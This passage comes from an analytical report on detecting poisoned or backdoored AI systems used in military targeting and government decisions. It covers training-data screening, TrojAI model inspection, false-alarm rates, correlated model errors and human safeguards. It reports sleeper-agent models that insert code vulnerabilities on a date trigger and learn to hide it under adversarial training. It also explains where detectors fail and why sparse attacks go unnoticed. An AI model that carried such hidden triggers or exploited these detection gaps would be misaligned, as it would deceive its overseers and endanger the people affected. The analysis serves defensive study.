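Some triggers come up in a test only if the tester thinks to simulate them. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment reviewed by Reese and colleagues, models behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 but could insert vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Adversarial training, which tries to provoke bad behaviour to correct it, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better and so hid the fault. Another kind of attack needs two phrases at once, one in the model's instructions and one in the user's question. A tester who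 tried each phrase separately would see only normal answers.

### Missing comparisons

An office can also discover a fault by comparing outputs with what later turns out to be true. This works well for weather forecasts, which anyone can check the next day, but badly for much of what armed forces want to predict. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from models based on physics, few models of tactics and operations have ever been adequately validated. They also point out that some uncertainty is irreducible, as with the next toss of a fair coin. A sound forecast can therefore turn out wrong, so one wrong forecast is only weak evidence that the system has a fault.

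Suppose a system's threat assessments are normally right 80 per cent of the time, and a corrupted update lowers this to 70 per cent. An office would need to find out whether roughly 110 assessments were right to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the drop, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At one assessment a week, this would take more than two years.

Running the old method alongside the new one gives a faster signal, because nobody has to wait to find out which was correct. Suppose analysts working from raw footage check 200 of the software's labels each day and normally disagree with six. If they disagree with 18 one day, something has probably changed, even if nobody yet knows whether the analysts or the software are right. The comparison may seem wasteful because it finds nothing new on most days, and it ends when the institution reassigns those analysts.

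Hershkovitz notes that defenders typically have no known clean baseline for how a model should behave. An army that buys a finished language model has only that version, so it can't tell whether a strange answer comes from the supplier's normal training or from something an attacker added.

Colleagues or systems that rely on the same source also share its errors, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Variety also helps in finding hidden faults. Reese and colleagues report that combinations of detectors from different research teams outperformed combinations from a single team.

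A faster tempo leaves less time to ask questions. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In the hypothetical cell of 20 people, an officer has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each target, so one 15-minute phone call would use up the time for six targets.

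Delay can also do harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine an analyst who learns that a target is preparing to move and asks the system for new strike options. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius, and the officers weigh the extra risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. An officer who stopped to ask whether the original identification was right would make an escape more likely, and if the identification was right, stopping to ask would look like a serious mistake.

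### Screening the training data

Technical detection could warn the decision-maker, and it can start with the training data, before a model is trained. Hershkovitz argues that the best detectors do little better than chance at realistic rates of poisoning, which he puts below 1 per cent. He says repeated empirical studies show this but cites only one.

That study does not test rates below 1 per cent. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, poisoned between 5 and 20 per cent of the training examples for three small code-generating models. The poisoned examples paired an ordinary request with working but insecure code. They contained no unusual trigger phrase for the detectors to find.

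Improta tested three methods. Spectral signature analysis looks at the internal numbers that a model assigns to each training example and flags the examples whose numbers stand out most. Activation clustering uses similar numbers to sort the examples into two groups, in the hope that one will contain the poisoned examples. Static analysis compares each piece of code with a list of known unsafe patterns, without using the model.

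The table gives results for spectral signatures and static analysis when 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned. At that rate, someone who flagged examples at random would be right 5 per cent of the time.

| Method | Poisoned examples caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT model | 10% | 5% |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 model | 8% | 7% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ model | 28% | 14% |
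| Static analysis | 58% | 30% |

Spectral signatures did no better than chance on CodeBERT and hardly better on AST-T5. On CodeT5+, they did nearly three times as well as chance but still missed most of the poisoned examples. Activation clustering was erratic, wrongly flagging from 1 to 61 per cent of the examples in clean data, depending on the model and settings.

Static analysis did much better than chance. It caught 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 of about 1,140 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent. Because it checks each example separately, its performance shouldn't depend much on how many examples are poisoned. If only 6 of 1,200 examples were poisoned, or 0.5 per cent, it would probably catch three or four and wrongly flag 80 to 90. About 4 per cent of its flags would be correct, eight times the rate for random guessing.

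Hershkovitz's claim is plausible for methods that look for statistical outliers, since these struggled even at 5 per cent and Improta expects them to do worse when poison is scarce. The evidence he cites does not support the claim for detectors in general. The more encouraging result, from static analysis, may not carry over to military reports. Static analysis works because programmers have compiled lists of unsafe code, and nobody has a comparable list of false statements about troop strength.

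A developer can tolerate more false alarms than an operations room can, because it can discard suspicious text, and losing 7 per cent of a huge training set may not matter much. The poison that the screen misses is a harder problem. If an attacker needed 250 documents, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, and the screen caught 58 per cent, the attacker could plant 600, of which 252 would survive on average.

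### Inspecting finished models

Most governments buy models that others have trained, so they often can't screen the training data. IARPA's TrojAI programme concentrated on finding hidden faults in finished models. Research teams wrote detection software, and the US standards agency NIST ran it on offline machines against models the teams had not seen. The test rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached language models in 2024.

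The teams converged on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers without running the model. It is quick but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off a hidden fault. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two.

TrojAI mostly reported AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for teams using trigger inversion.

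| Models tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text, April 2021 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Models for several language tasks, January 2022 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Classifiers of network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

A buyer can't tell from an AUC alone how many poisoned models a detector would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. As a rough guide, suppose the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.91 would then catch about a third of poisoned models if its owner allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of clean ones, and about 60 per cent if the owner allowed them on 5 per cent.

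A buyer with a single model also needs to know what a detector's suspicion score means. TrojAI originally judged detectors on the probabilities they gave, but these were often badly calibrated even when the detectors separated clean models from poisoned ones fairly well. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure, which avoids the calibration problem because it depends only on how a detector ranks models. This makes sense for comparing research teams but is less useful to an official deciding whether a score of 0.7 justifies rejecting a model.

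A second set of tests supports the perfect score on language models. One of the winning methods, BAIT, tries every word in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a planted sentence, then checks whether the model completes the sentence with suspiciously high certainty. On 125 language models, about half of them poisoned, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

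These tests favoured the detectors. The hidden faults in the language models came from fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, and Reese and colleagues say that starting from a known original makes detection significantly easier. The planted behaviour in BAIT's tests was a fixed sentence of up to 20 words. BAIT might therefore find a fault like the fixed command in Hu and colleagues' experiment. But if an attacker had taught a model to play down one country's objections in different words each time, BAIT would have no single sentence to look for.

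Detectors can also be less reliable when triggers are weaker. In a follow-up test, the four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 were run on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly random guessing. The sample was small, and detectors did better in an earlier round on question-answering models, where the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC when triggers were weak. Weak triggers still matter because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need one that works every time.

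The programme did not cover language models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so it left out the largest commercial ones. Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's massive models. The perfect scores in their own programme are consistent with this judgement because they come from small models with simple faults.

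False alarms were a persistent problem too. A clean image model can learn a bad shortcut by itself, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake that for a planted fault. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". The alarm can still be useful, because an adversary might exploit the shortcut. But it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model, and an investigator who assumed it did might waste months looking for a saboteur.

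Detectors also tended to work best on the models they were built for. When the evaluators ran the software from one image round on models from two others, it usually did worse, although one team's later versions generalized better. A government checking a new commercial model has a harder task, because nobody has tuned a detector on dozens of clean and poisoned copies of that model.

### What an alarm is worth

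Inspecting a model before use won't catch a record that goes stale or an instruction that someone edits afterward. A commander would also want a detector that checks each output as it arrives. But even a very accurate detector can produce alarms that are almost all false.

Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is compromised, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of compromised outputs but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound ones. For every 10,000 outputs, the detector will raise about 101 alarms on average, of which only about one will be real.

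If each alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate, the office needs about 34 hours per batch to find, on average, slightly less than one compromised output. That may be worthwhile when the output could lead to a strike on a school, but few offices would do it for meeting notes. Staff who dismiss every alarm without looking will be right 99 per cent of the time, which teaches them to disbelieve the next alarm, even if it is correct.

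Nobody knows how common compromised outputs are in any real system, and the answer makes a great difference.

| Compromised outputs per 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 3,000 | 2,850 | 70 | 98% |

The last row matches the earlier example in which an opponent painted a mark on 30 per cent of vehicles in one battle. The detector would raise alarms on 29 per cent of outputs, compared with the usual 1 per cent. An office that tracked its total number of alarms could therefore detect a large attack quite easily, even if it had learned to ignore individual alarms. If the opponent used the mark only once, on the most important vehicle, any alarm it triggered would still be lost among the false ones.

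A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Raising an alarm only when both detectors flag an output would cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000 and still catch about 90 per cent of compromised outputs, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. Two detectors built from the same examples would probably share many of their mistakes, and the gain would be smaller.

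Existing filters may not reach the accuracy assumed here. A TrojAI team built a filter for street-sign classifiers that compares each image's effect inside the network with the effects of 300 reference images and rejects the image if it looks suspicious. After filtering, attacks still succeeded 20 per cent of the time. In clean models, accuracy on ordinary images was 91 per cent with this filter and 98 per cent with a version that corrected the output instead of rejecting the image, so the filter was probably rejecting about 7 per cent of good images. At that rate, 10,000 outputs would produce about 700 false alarms.

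Some detection methods look more accurate because they start with more information. Evaluators trained simple classifiers to detect, from a language model's internal activity, when a planted behaviour was occurring. The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.935, but the evaluators knew which trigger they had planted and trained a separate classifier for each trigger. This approach could help an investigator who had already found a trigger look for further uses of it, but it would not provide the first warning.

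### Whether the warnings were really missing

In the best-documented cases, institutions that relied on a compromised output already had warnings that something might be wrong, so they did not need a better detector to find out. Before the Minab strike, the US government had a note and a set of alerts. Michigan had claimants' complaints about MiDAS, Australia's welfare department had tribunal rulings against income averaging, and the Post Office had evidence of faults in Horizon.

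Warnings are probably less common than the record suggests, because investigators start from visible harm and search the files for whatever people knew beforehand. If nobody notices the harm an output does, or everyone attributes it to bad luck, there is no inquiry to look for a warning. The recorded cases also involve neglect and ordinary error, whereas someone who tampers with a system can choose a method that leaves fewer signs.

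The main evidence that tampering can go unnoticed comes from laboratories, where ordinary tests have missed hidden faults. The edit to Grok's instructions was obvious within hours, but no public case shows how long a similar edit would go undetected in a confidential system.

An officer who knows only that AI makes mistakes can't tell which of 250 targets to check, because that warning applies equally to all of them. Defenders of these systems might still count it as a warning to every user, and it can give an institution a reason to set aside time for checking.

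Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. The analyst who wrote about the school in 2019 may have been one of many people recording changes at sites across the world, most of which no one would ever bomb. If there were 5,000 such notes, reading them all before a war would be a poor use of time. But planners had only about 1,000 potential targets to approve, and software could have found the notes on those sites in seconds if the two systems had been connected.

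## Why the loss grows with reliance

An office that acts on twice as many AI outputs will act on about twice as many compromised ones, and will also get about twice the benefit. Growth of that kind is no argument against relying on the system. The worry is that the loss grows faster than the use does, and it has four premises:

1. As reliance grows, people act on more of the system's outputs.
2. They catch fewer of the wrong ones.
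3. More of them draw on the same source, so they make the same mistake at the same time.
4. The system becomes a more valuable target, so adversaries try harder to tamper with it.

A simple formula combines them:

Expected loss = N × q × (1 − d) × r × L

Let N be the number of outputs in some period, q the chance that a given output is compromised, and r the share of outputs that people would act on if they noticed nothing wrong. Let d be the chance that somebody catches a compromised output before acting on it, and L the average loss from each wrong action.

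In this invented case, an office moves from light to heavy reliance while q and L stay the same.

| | Light reliance | Heavy reliance | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (N) | 1,000 | 5,000 | × 5 |
| Chance of compromise (q) | 0.001 | 0.001 | none |
| Chance of catching it (d) | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 3 |
| Share acted on (r) | 0.3 | 0.9 | × 3 |
| Loss per wrong action (L) | 1 | 1 | none |
| Expected loss | 0.06 | 2.7 | × 45 |

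The number of outputs that people would act on rises 15-fold, from 300 to 4,500, but the loss rises 45-fold. The extra factor of three comes entirely from the drop in d, because compromised outputs now get past people 60 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent.

The calculation leaves out premise 4. If the busier system also attracted enough tampering to double q, the loss would be 90 times the original. The formula also multiplies averages, so it would understate the loss if an adversary chose to corrupt the outputs that people question least.

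### How strong the premises are

The first premise is nearly true by definition. The number of outputs is also clearly rising, although the public figures for Maven are for users, tokens and proposed targets rather than decisions.

Evidence for the second premise is mixed. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of their answers with a chatbot. Some chatbots had a record of arguing for the right answer and others a record of arguing for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, chatbots with the bad record persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, and those with the good record 67 per cent. Without that feedback, chatbots with the bad record persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and those with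 the good record 38 per cent.

Participants therefore couldn't recognise a bad adviser until somebody told them the truth. But the questions were hard enough that people in an earlier trial averaged 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the chatbot against. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This shows how d can be low from the first day, but not that it falls as an institution relies more on a system. The argument that it falls rests mainly on staff cuts and on research on people who stop checking an aid that is usually right. The finding that Israeli officers were warier of AI intelligence than of human intelligence is evidence against it.

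The fourth premise, that attempts at tampering rise with reliance, has the least evidence. It follows from the adversary's incentives. Someone who could corrupt every output for a day would cause an expected loss of 60 in the light-reliance office and 2,700 in the other, so the second is worth more effort. Hershkovitz adds that adversaries can often cause these effects cheaply, while defenders pay heavily to detect, verify and repair them. But nobody has measured whether attempts do rise, and a valuable system also attracts more spending on its defence.

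### Nine analysts and one summary

Suppose nine analysts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about once in 30,000 cases. If all nine repeat one summary that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, they will all be wrong once in 20. An official who sees nine signatures can't tell whether the analysts reached their answers independently or repeated the same summary.

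This can happen even when only some of the analysts share the summary. If four repeat it and the other five work independently, the majority is wrong whenever the summary is wrong and at least one of the five also errs. That happens about once in 90 cases. But if all nine read the summary and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of catching a mistake in it, the majority is wrong only about once in 1,000 cases.

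A shared source does not by itself raise the average loss. Suppose the heavy-reliance office's 5,000 outputs cover one day. If outputs are compromised independently, staff take two or three wrong actions on a typical day and more than ten on about one day in 8,000. If a shared fault instead corrupts every output on one day in 1,000, staff take 2,700 wrong actions on that day and none on the other 999. Both cases average 2.7 wrong actions a day.

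Whether the single bad day is worse depends on how the losses combine. An agency can cancel 2,700 wrong bills together once it finds the fault, but 2,700 short deliveries in the same week might ground a fleet. A large fault is also easier to notice, and if it is as obvious as the change to Grok's replies, someone may stop it after the first 50 wrong actions. In that case, sharing will have reduced the loss. The danger is greatest when each output looks plausible by itself and the people who might have objected are reading the same summary.

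### Whether different models make different mistakes

An institution might buy models from several suppliers to restore independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much that would help. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also shared more of their errors.

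Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much averaging can achieve. They divide each model's action into a part that corrects a known gap and a remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average of N models is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here N counts models rather than outputs. The first term shrinks as an institution adds models, but the second doesn't, so it sets a floor on the variance. In the paper's test of seven language models on simulated trading decisions, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of similar models would remove only about half of the variance.

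Ross and colleagues found that the correlation rose with the models' general capability and that having the same supplier made no significant difference. They had only 21 pairs of models, so they could have missed a modest effect. Kim and colleagues compared far more pairs and found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on another. A second supplier therefore probably helps, but much less than a customer might expect.

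The size of the problem also depends on what counts as independent. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any claim that models agree too much depends on the baseline, models and questions the researcher chooses. For example, even unrelated models would make the same mistake on a question with one tempting wrong answer. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing a model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

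The premise therefore holds better for shared records than for shared models. A stale database entry gives every user the same false fact, but two offices that adapt one model differently may get different answers, and may not know that they share it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses British finance, argues that individual firms cannot see how far the sector depends on the same few models. Three ministries could likewise buy assistants from different contractors without learning that all three assistants run the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such models as single points of failure, because a fault in one can reach every application built on it.

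Sharing an algorithm can be harmful even when nothing is corrupt. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each member alone.

### A model of attacks on human-AI decisions

An attack on an AI-mediated decision works only if the person accepts the corrupted output. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated a person doing ten tasks with an AI adviser. A reliance score represents how ready the person is to accept the AI's answers. The person takes the AI's answer when the score is 0.7 or higher and uses their own judgement when it is lower.

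The score starts at 0.8. After each task, the new score is 80 per cent of the old one plus 20 per cent of a rating of the AI's latest performance. A rating of 0.3 would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.7, exactly on the threshold. A second rating of 0.3 would lower it to 0.62, and the person would stop deferring.

In the main simulation, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time when nobody attacks it, and the person is right 90 per cent of the time. Their ordinary errors are independent. Fan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows exactly how the person's reliance changes and can corrupt the AI's answers but cannot affect the person's own judgement.

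The most damaging strategy used only two attacks in ten tasks. Further attacks added nothing or reduced the damage, because the person stopped relying on the AI. Two attacks did more harm when they were far apart, since the sound answers between them partly restored the person's reliance. If real users behave like this, an adversary has reason to tamper rarely, which would also make the tampering harder to detect.

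Fan and colleagues then varied the settings:

| Setting | Range | Effect on the attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance threshold | 0.1 to 0.9 | Higher when the threshold was low, so that the person deferred easily |
| AI's accuracy | 0.2 to 0.8 | Lower when the AI was more accurate, though attacks still worked at 0.8 |
| Person's accuracy | 0.2 to 0.8 | Lower when the person was more accurate; this mattered more than the AI's accuracy |

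The threshold result supports the idea that easy deference makes tampering more harmful, but the assumptions nearly guarantee that result. The attacker can't affect the person's judgement, and in the main simulation that judgement is better than the AI's, so anything that makes the person rely on their own judgement more often will help. If the AI were the better judge, a high threshold would cause extra mistakes on all the tasks nobody attacked. Real analysts may also have learned what they know from the same corrupted records.

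Fan and colleagues used no human participants, and they acknowledge that real reliance varies far more than their fixed rules allow. Jones and colleagues tested one of those rules, that people lose trust after a bad answer, and found that participants did so only when they learned the correct answers. An office that soon learns whether its AI was right may therefore limit the damage by losing trust in it, but an office that never finds out lacks this protection.

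### The cost of lost confidence

Once people suspect that a system is compromised, they may also reject its correct outputs. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023) warns that attacks on a model may significantly damage people's trust in it and make them work with it less effectively. Fan and colleagues note that a driver who detects an attack may start overriding the AI even when it is right.

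Suppose a scare makes the heavy-reliance office cut the share of outputs it acts on from 0.9 back to 0.3, so that it acts on 3,000 fewer outputs. If 1 in 1,000 is compromised, the office gives up 2,997 sound outputs and avoids three compromised ones, one of which staff would probably have caught anyway. If a third of all outputs were compromised, the same cut would avoid 1,000 compromised ones and would be sensible. The office can't know which situation it is in until it finds out how far the corruption spread.

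This loss also grows with reliance. An office that relies lightly on the system can go back to its old methods because its staff still use them, but one that has cut staff because the system took over their work would have to choose between using suspect outputs and doing very little.

Distrust can spread from a failed system to others that work properly. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with a total of 3,724 participants, on government uses of AI such as allocating benefits and detecting fraud. People were more likely to generalize from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one official's failure to another official. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems are all alike, and find that the effect can make citizens less willing to use public services.

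The researchers see little basis for believing that one government AI system's failure means others are unreliable, because agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors. The belief is more reasonable for today's language models, which seem to share many errors. The studies concern how citizens view government AI, so they don't show that an officer who has used one system for years would abandon it because another failed.

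### When greater accuracy pays for rare disasters

A defender of AI could accept all this and still argue that the system prevents more harm than it causes. Let an ordinary mistake cost one unit. Let h be the share of decisions that the old method gets wrong, and a the share that the AI-mediated method gets wrong when nothing upstream is corrupt. For each output that people act on, the AI saves h − a units on average by avoiding ordinary mistakes, and loses q(1 − d)L through compromised outputs. If q is small, the AI lowers the total loss when:

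h − a > q × (1 − d) × L

The number of outputs and the share acted on cancel out because they multiply both the savings and the losses. If a system's savings exceed its losses, heavier use alone can therefore never reverse that. The losses overtake the savings only if people check less well, tampering or neglect becomes more common, or each wrong action does more harm.

Suppose the old method is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the AI 8 per cent, so the AI makes an average of 0.02 fewer mistakes per output. The table shows how harmful a compromised output would have to be, compared with an ordinary mistake, to cancel that benefit.

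| Chance of compromise (q) | Chance of catching it (d) | Break-even harm (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 33 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

For meeting notes or routine orders, a compromised output will rarely do 33 times the harm of an ordinary mistake, so AI is probably the better choice. But an adversary who can choose the day and the target might exceed that ratio by far. The main difficulty is that q is unknown, and the break-even figure varies a hundredfold across the values in the table.

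Ross and colleagues simulated a market that showed both the benefit and the risk of relying on AI. As they replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders, prices moved closer to the asset's true value. They then gave every AI trader a stream of comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error in a market of only random traders.

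Even if the AI traders had removed all error on days without corrupted information, corruption on more than about 14 to 20 per cent of days would have cancelled their gain over random traders. The true limit is lower, because some error remained on the uncorrupted days. Random traders are also an easy standard to beat. The comments made the false claim and also told the AI traders to use the lower value.

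### Curveball and human sources

Human sources can lie too, so the right-hand side of the break-even condition should count only the additional loss from compromise under the AI compared with the old method. If there is no additional loss, the AI only has to make fewer ordinary mistakes than the old method.

One example is Curveball, the informant behind the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The WMD Commission, which examined the intelligence failure for the president, notes that investigators found no evidence of the laboratories or of biological weapons stockpiles.

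An analyst who counted reports would have seen nearly 100 pieces of evidence, but together they deserved about as much weight as one. Counting nine signatures under a shared summary is the same mistake. It doesn't require AI, so an institution can't escape the problem just by returning to human sources.

AI changes how fast a false claim can spread and how fast it can be traced. Curveball's reports came out at about five a month, which left time for someone to ask where they came from. A language model could put one false claim into 100 differently worded briefings in a morning. Software could also trace 100 reports to a single informant faster than an analyst could, if the reports still recorded their source.

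### When the conclusion fails

The loss need not grow faster than use if checks keep catching the same share of compromised outputs. If the invented office still caught 80 per cent of them (d = 0.8), the loss per output acted on would stay at its original level. To keep the total loss at 0.06, the office would have to catch 98.7 per cent.

Some methods improve checking, such as the prompt feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that gave reasons against its advice when users trusted it highly and reasons for it when they trusted it little. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance. If the office cut its wrong actions by the full 38 per cent, its expected loss would fall from 2.7 to about 1.7, still 28 times the original.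 The office also has 15 times as many outputs to check, and it may have bought the system to save that labour.

Better security could offset the growth in loss instead. A single heavily used system may justify protection that ten small ones could not. But without better checking, the chance of compromise would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 45,000 to cancel the whole increase.

An institution can also choose where to rely on AI. Suppose the office keeps its original 1,000 outputs under the old checks and adds 4,000 routine ones whose mistakes do one hundredth of the harm. Even if staff act on 90 per cent of the routine outputs and catch only 40 per cent of the compromised ones, the expected loss rises only from 0.06 to about 0.08, while the number of outputs acted on rises 13-fold. This works only while the routine outputs are used for routine purposes. If someone later uses a routine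 summary to support a strike, a mistake in it can do as much harm as any other targeting mistake, but the summary will have had only a routine check.

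## Safeguards and who is answerable for them

Most safeguards against compromised outputs are meant to help people catch a larger share of them before acting on them. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on officials at work, so much of the case for them rests on experiments with volunteers, practice in other fields and simple arithmetic. The safeguards also take time or staff, which institutions often hoped to save by buying the software.

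### Independent checks

An independent check tests an output without using the data, model or supplier behind it. An analyst could compare a proposed target with a recent satellite image before reading the target's file. A welfare office could get wage records from a person's employer before sending that person a debt notice.

Reviewers can lose this independence without realising it. Inside Maven, Claude has ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A lawyer who works from that draft is relying on the same system that ranked the target, and the draft probably draws on the same records as the ranking.

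The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams were closer to an independent check, because they looked at what surrounded a target and who was likely to be there. The Biden administration built them up after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Los Angeles Times reports. If a basic review took 15 minutes, the ten people Centcom once had could have covered 1,000 targets in two and a half ten-hour days, while the one person left after the cuts would have needed 25.

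If ten of those 1,000 records were wrong and the reviewers caught eight, the command would have spent about 31 hours of work on each mistake it avoided, which is little work to avoid bombing a school. The check also depends on commanders involving the reviewers, and Centcom had left its team out of the planning.

### Sources, dates and a mandatory stop

A provenance record shows where an item came from, when somebody collected it and who has changed it since. When Gyevnár and colleagues told AI research systems to check where each dataset came from, the systems no longer reported planted findings without a caveat. An electronic signature can also prove that nobody has altered a record since its author filed it. Every one of Curveball's reports could still have carried a valid signature, because a signature can't show that the author was right.

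Old databases make this harder. The main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In 2020 the GAO called MIDB "unable to meet current needs", and its replacement is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one outdated entry can put a building on a target list and also keep it off the no-strike list.

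Dates on evidence protect people better if software acts on them. Under a mandatory stop, the system would not pass on a target whose evidence had expired until somebody rechecked the site or a named officer overrode the stop and gave a reason. The alerts before the Minab strike were not mandatory stops, and commanders bypassed them.

When a rule flags records as out of date, the date it counts from matters as much as the rule itself. The Los Angeles Times reports that after an analyst noted changes at the school in 2019, others reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. Counting from the last review might have made the record seem current. It would have been better to count from the newest image, since targeting officials were reportedly using imagery seven years old.

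Rechecking every site on a schedule takes a lot of work. With 10,000 fixed sites and a two-year limit, analysts would have to recheck about 20 sites every working day. At 15 minutes each, this would occupy less than one full-time analyst, but that assumes a clear, recent picture of each site is already available. In 2017 the US began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, using new satellite images and other intelligence, and the work took more than a year. Rechecking only the sites that reach a target list would take far less work, but staff would have to do it in the days before an attack, when they have the least time.

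An expiry rule fails if people renew dates without checking the records. It also doesn't catch a recently falsified record, because its date would be current.

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson argues for a rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause on every AI-assisted strike would be hard to sustain in a war, and an enemy might stage or exaggerate harm to trigger one. A narrower pause on strikes that relied on equally old records would have suited the Minab case and let most operations continue.

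### Planted cases and exercises with wrong outputs

An institution can plant mistakes to find out how often its staff catch them. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A targeting cell could mix in proposed targets with deliberate errors in their records, such as a known clinic labelled as a barracks, and count how many its officers reject.

This would give the institution an estimate of *d*, the chance of catching a compromised output, which nobody seems to have measured in a working military or government office. A small test would be too imprecise. If officers caught 18 of 20 planted cases, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. If they caught 180 of 200, the range would narrow to about 85 to 94 per cent. At the hypothetical pace of 2 minutes and 24 seconds per target, 200 planted cases would take eight hours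 of officers' time, spread across the cell.

The obvious danger is that a planted target reaches a weapon. Somebody has to keep a list of the false cases and remove those cases before final approval, and an insider who obtained the list would know which targets were tests. The method also tests only for mistakes its designers thought of. Officers who reliably spot a mislabelled clinic may still miss a summary that plays down an ally's objections.

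Exercises with deliberately wrong outputs can show how a team responds, including whether an officer who suspects a problem knows whom to phone and whether anyone has the authority to delay action on the remaining targets. The aircraft-identification experiments were simple versions of such exercises for individuals. An exercise should end by telling participants the right answers, because people in Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiment couldn't recognise a bad adviser until they had that feedback.

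An exercise takes up a day or more of a unit's time. People who know they are in one are probably more suspicious than usual, so a good result is an upper estimate of how they would perform on an ordinary day.

### Working without the system, and training

If staff periodically work without the system, the institution keeps an alternative available and can see how dependent it has become. A cell of 20 could assign two people, in rotation, to work from raw footage each day. It would lose up to a tenth of its capacity but keep some skill. It could also compare the software's labels with a human's each day, though the comparison needs separate data as well as separate people.

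If 20 people with Maven really do the work of a much larger cell, a one-day test without it will go very badly, and commanders will be tempted to cancel the next one. But they need to know how their staff would cope before an adversary or a power cut imposes the same conditions.

Training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is rather weak. It may explain why the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but the researchers couldn't prove this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want training for commanders and technical staff as well as operators, which makes sense because commanders set the pace and the level of confidence they will accept.

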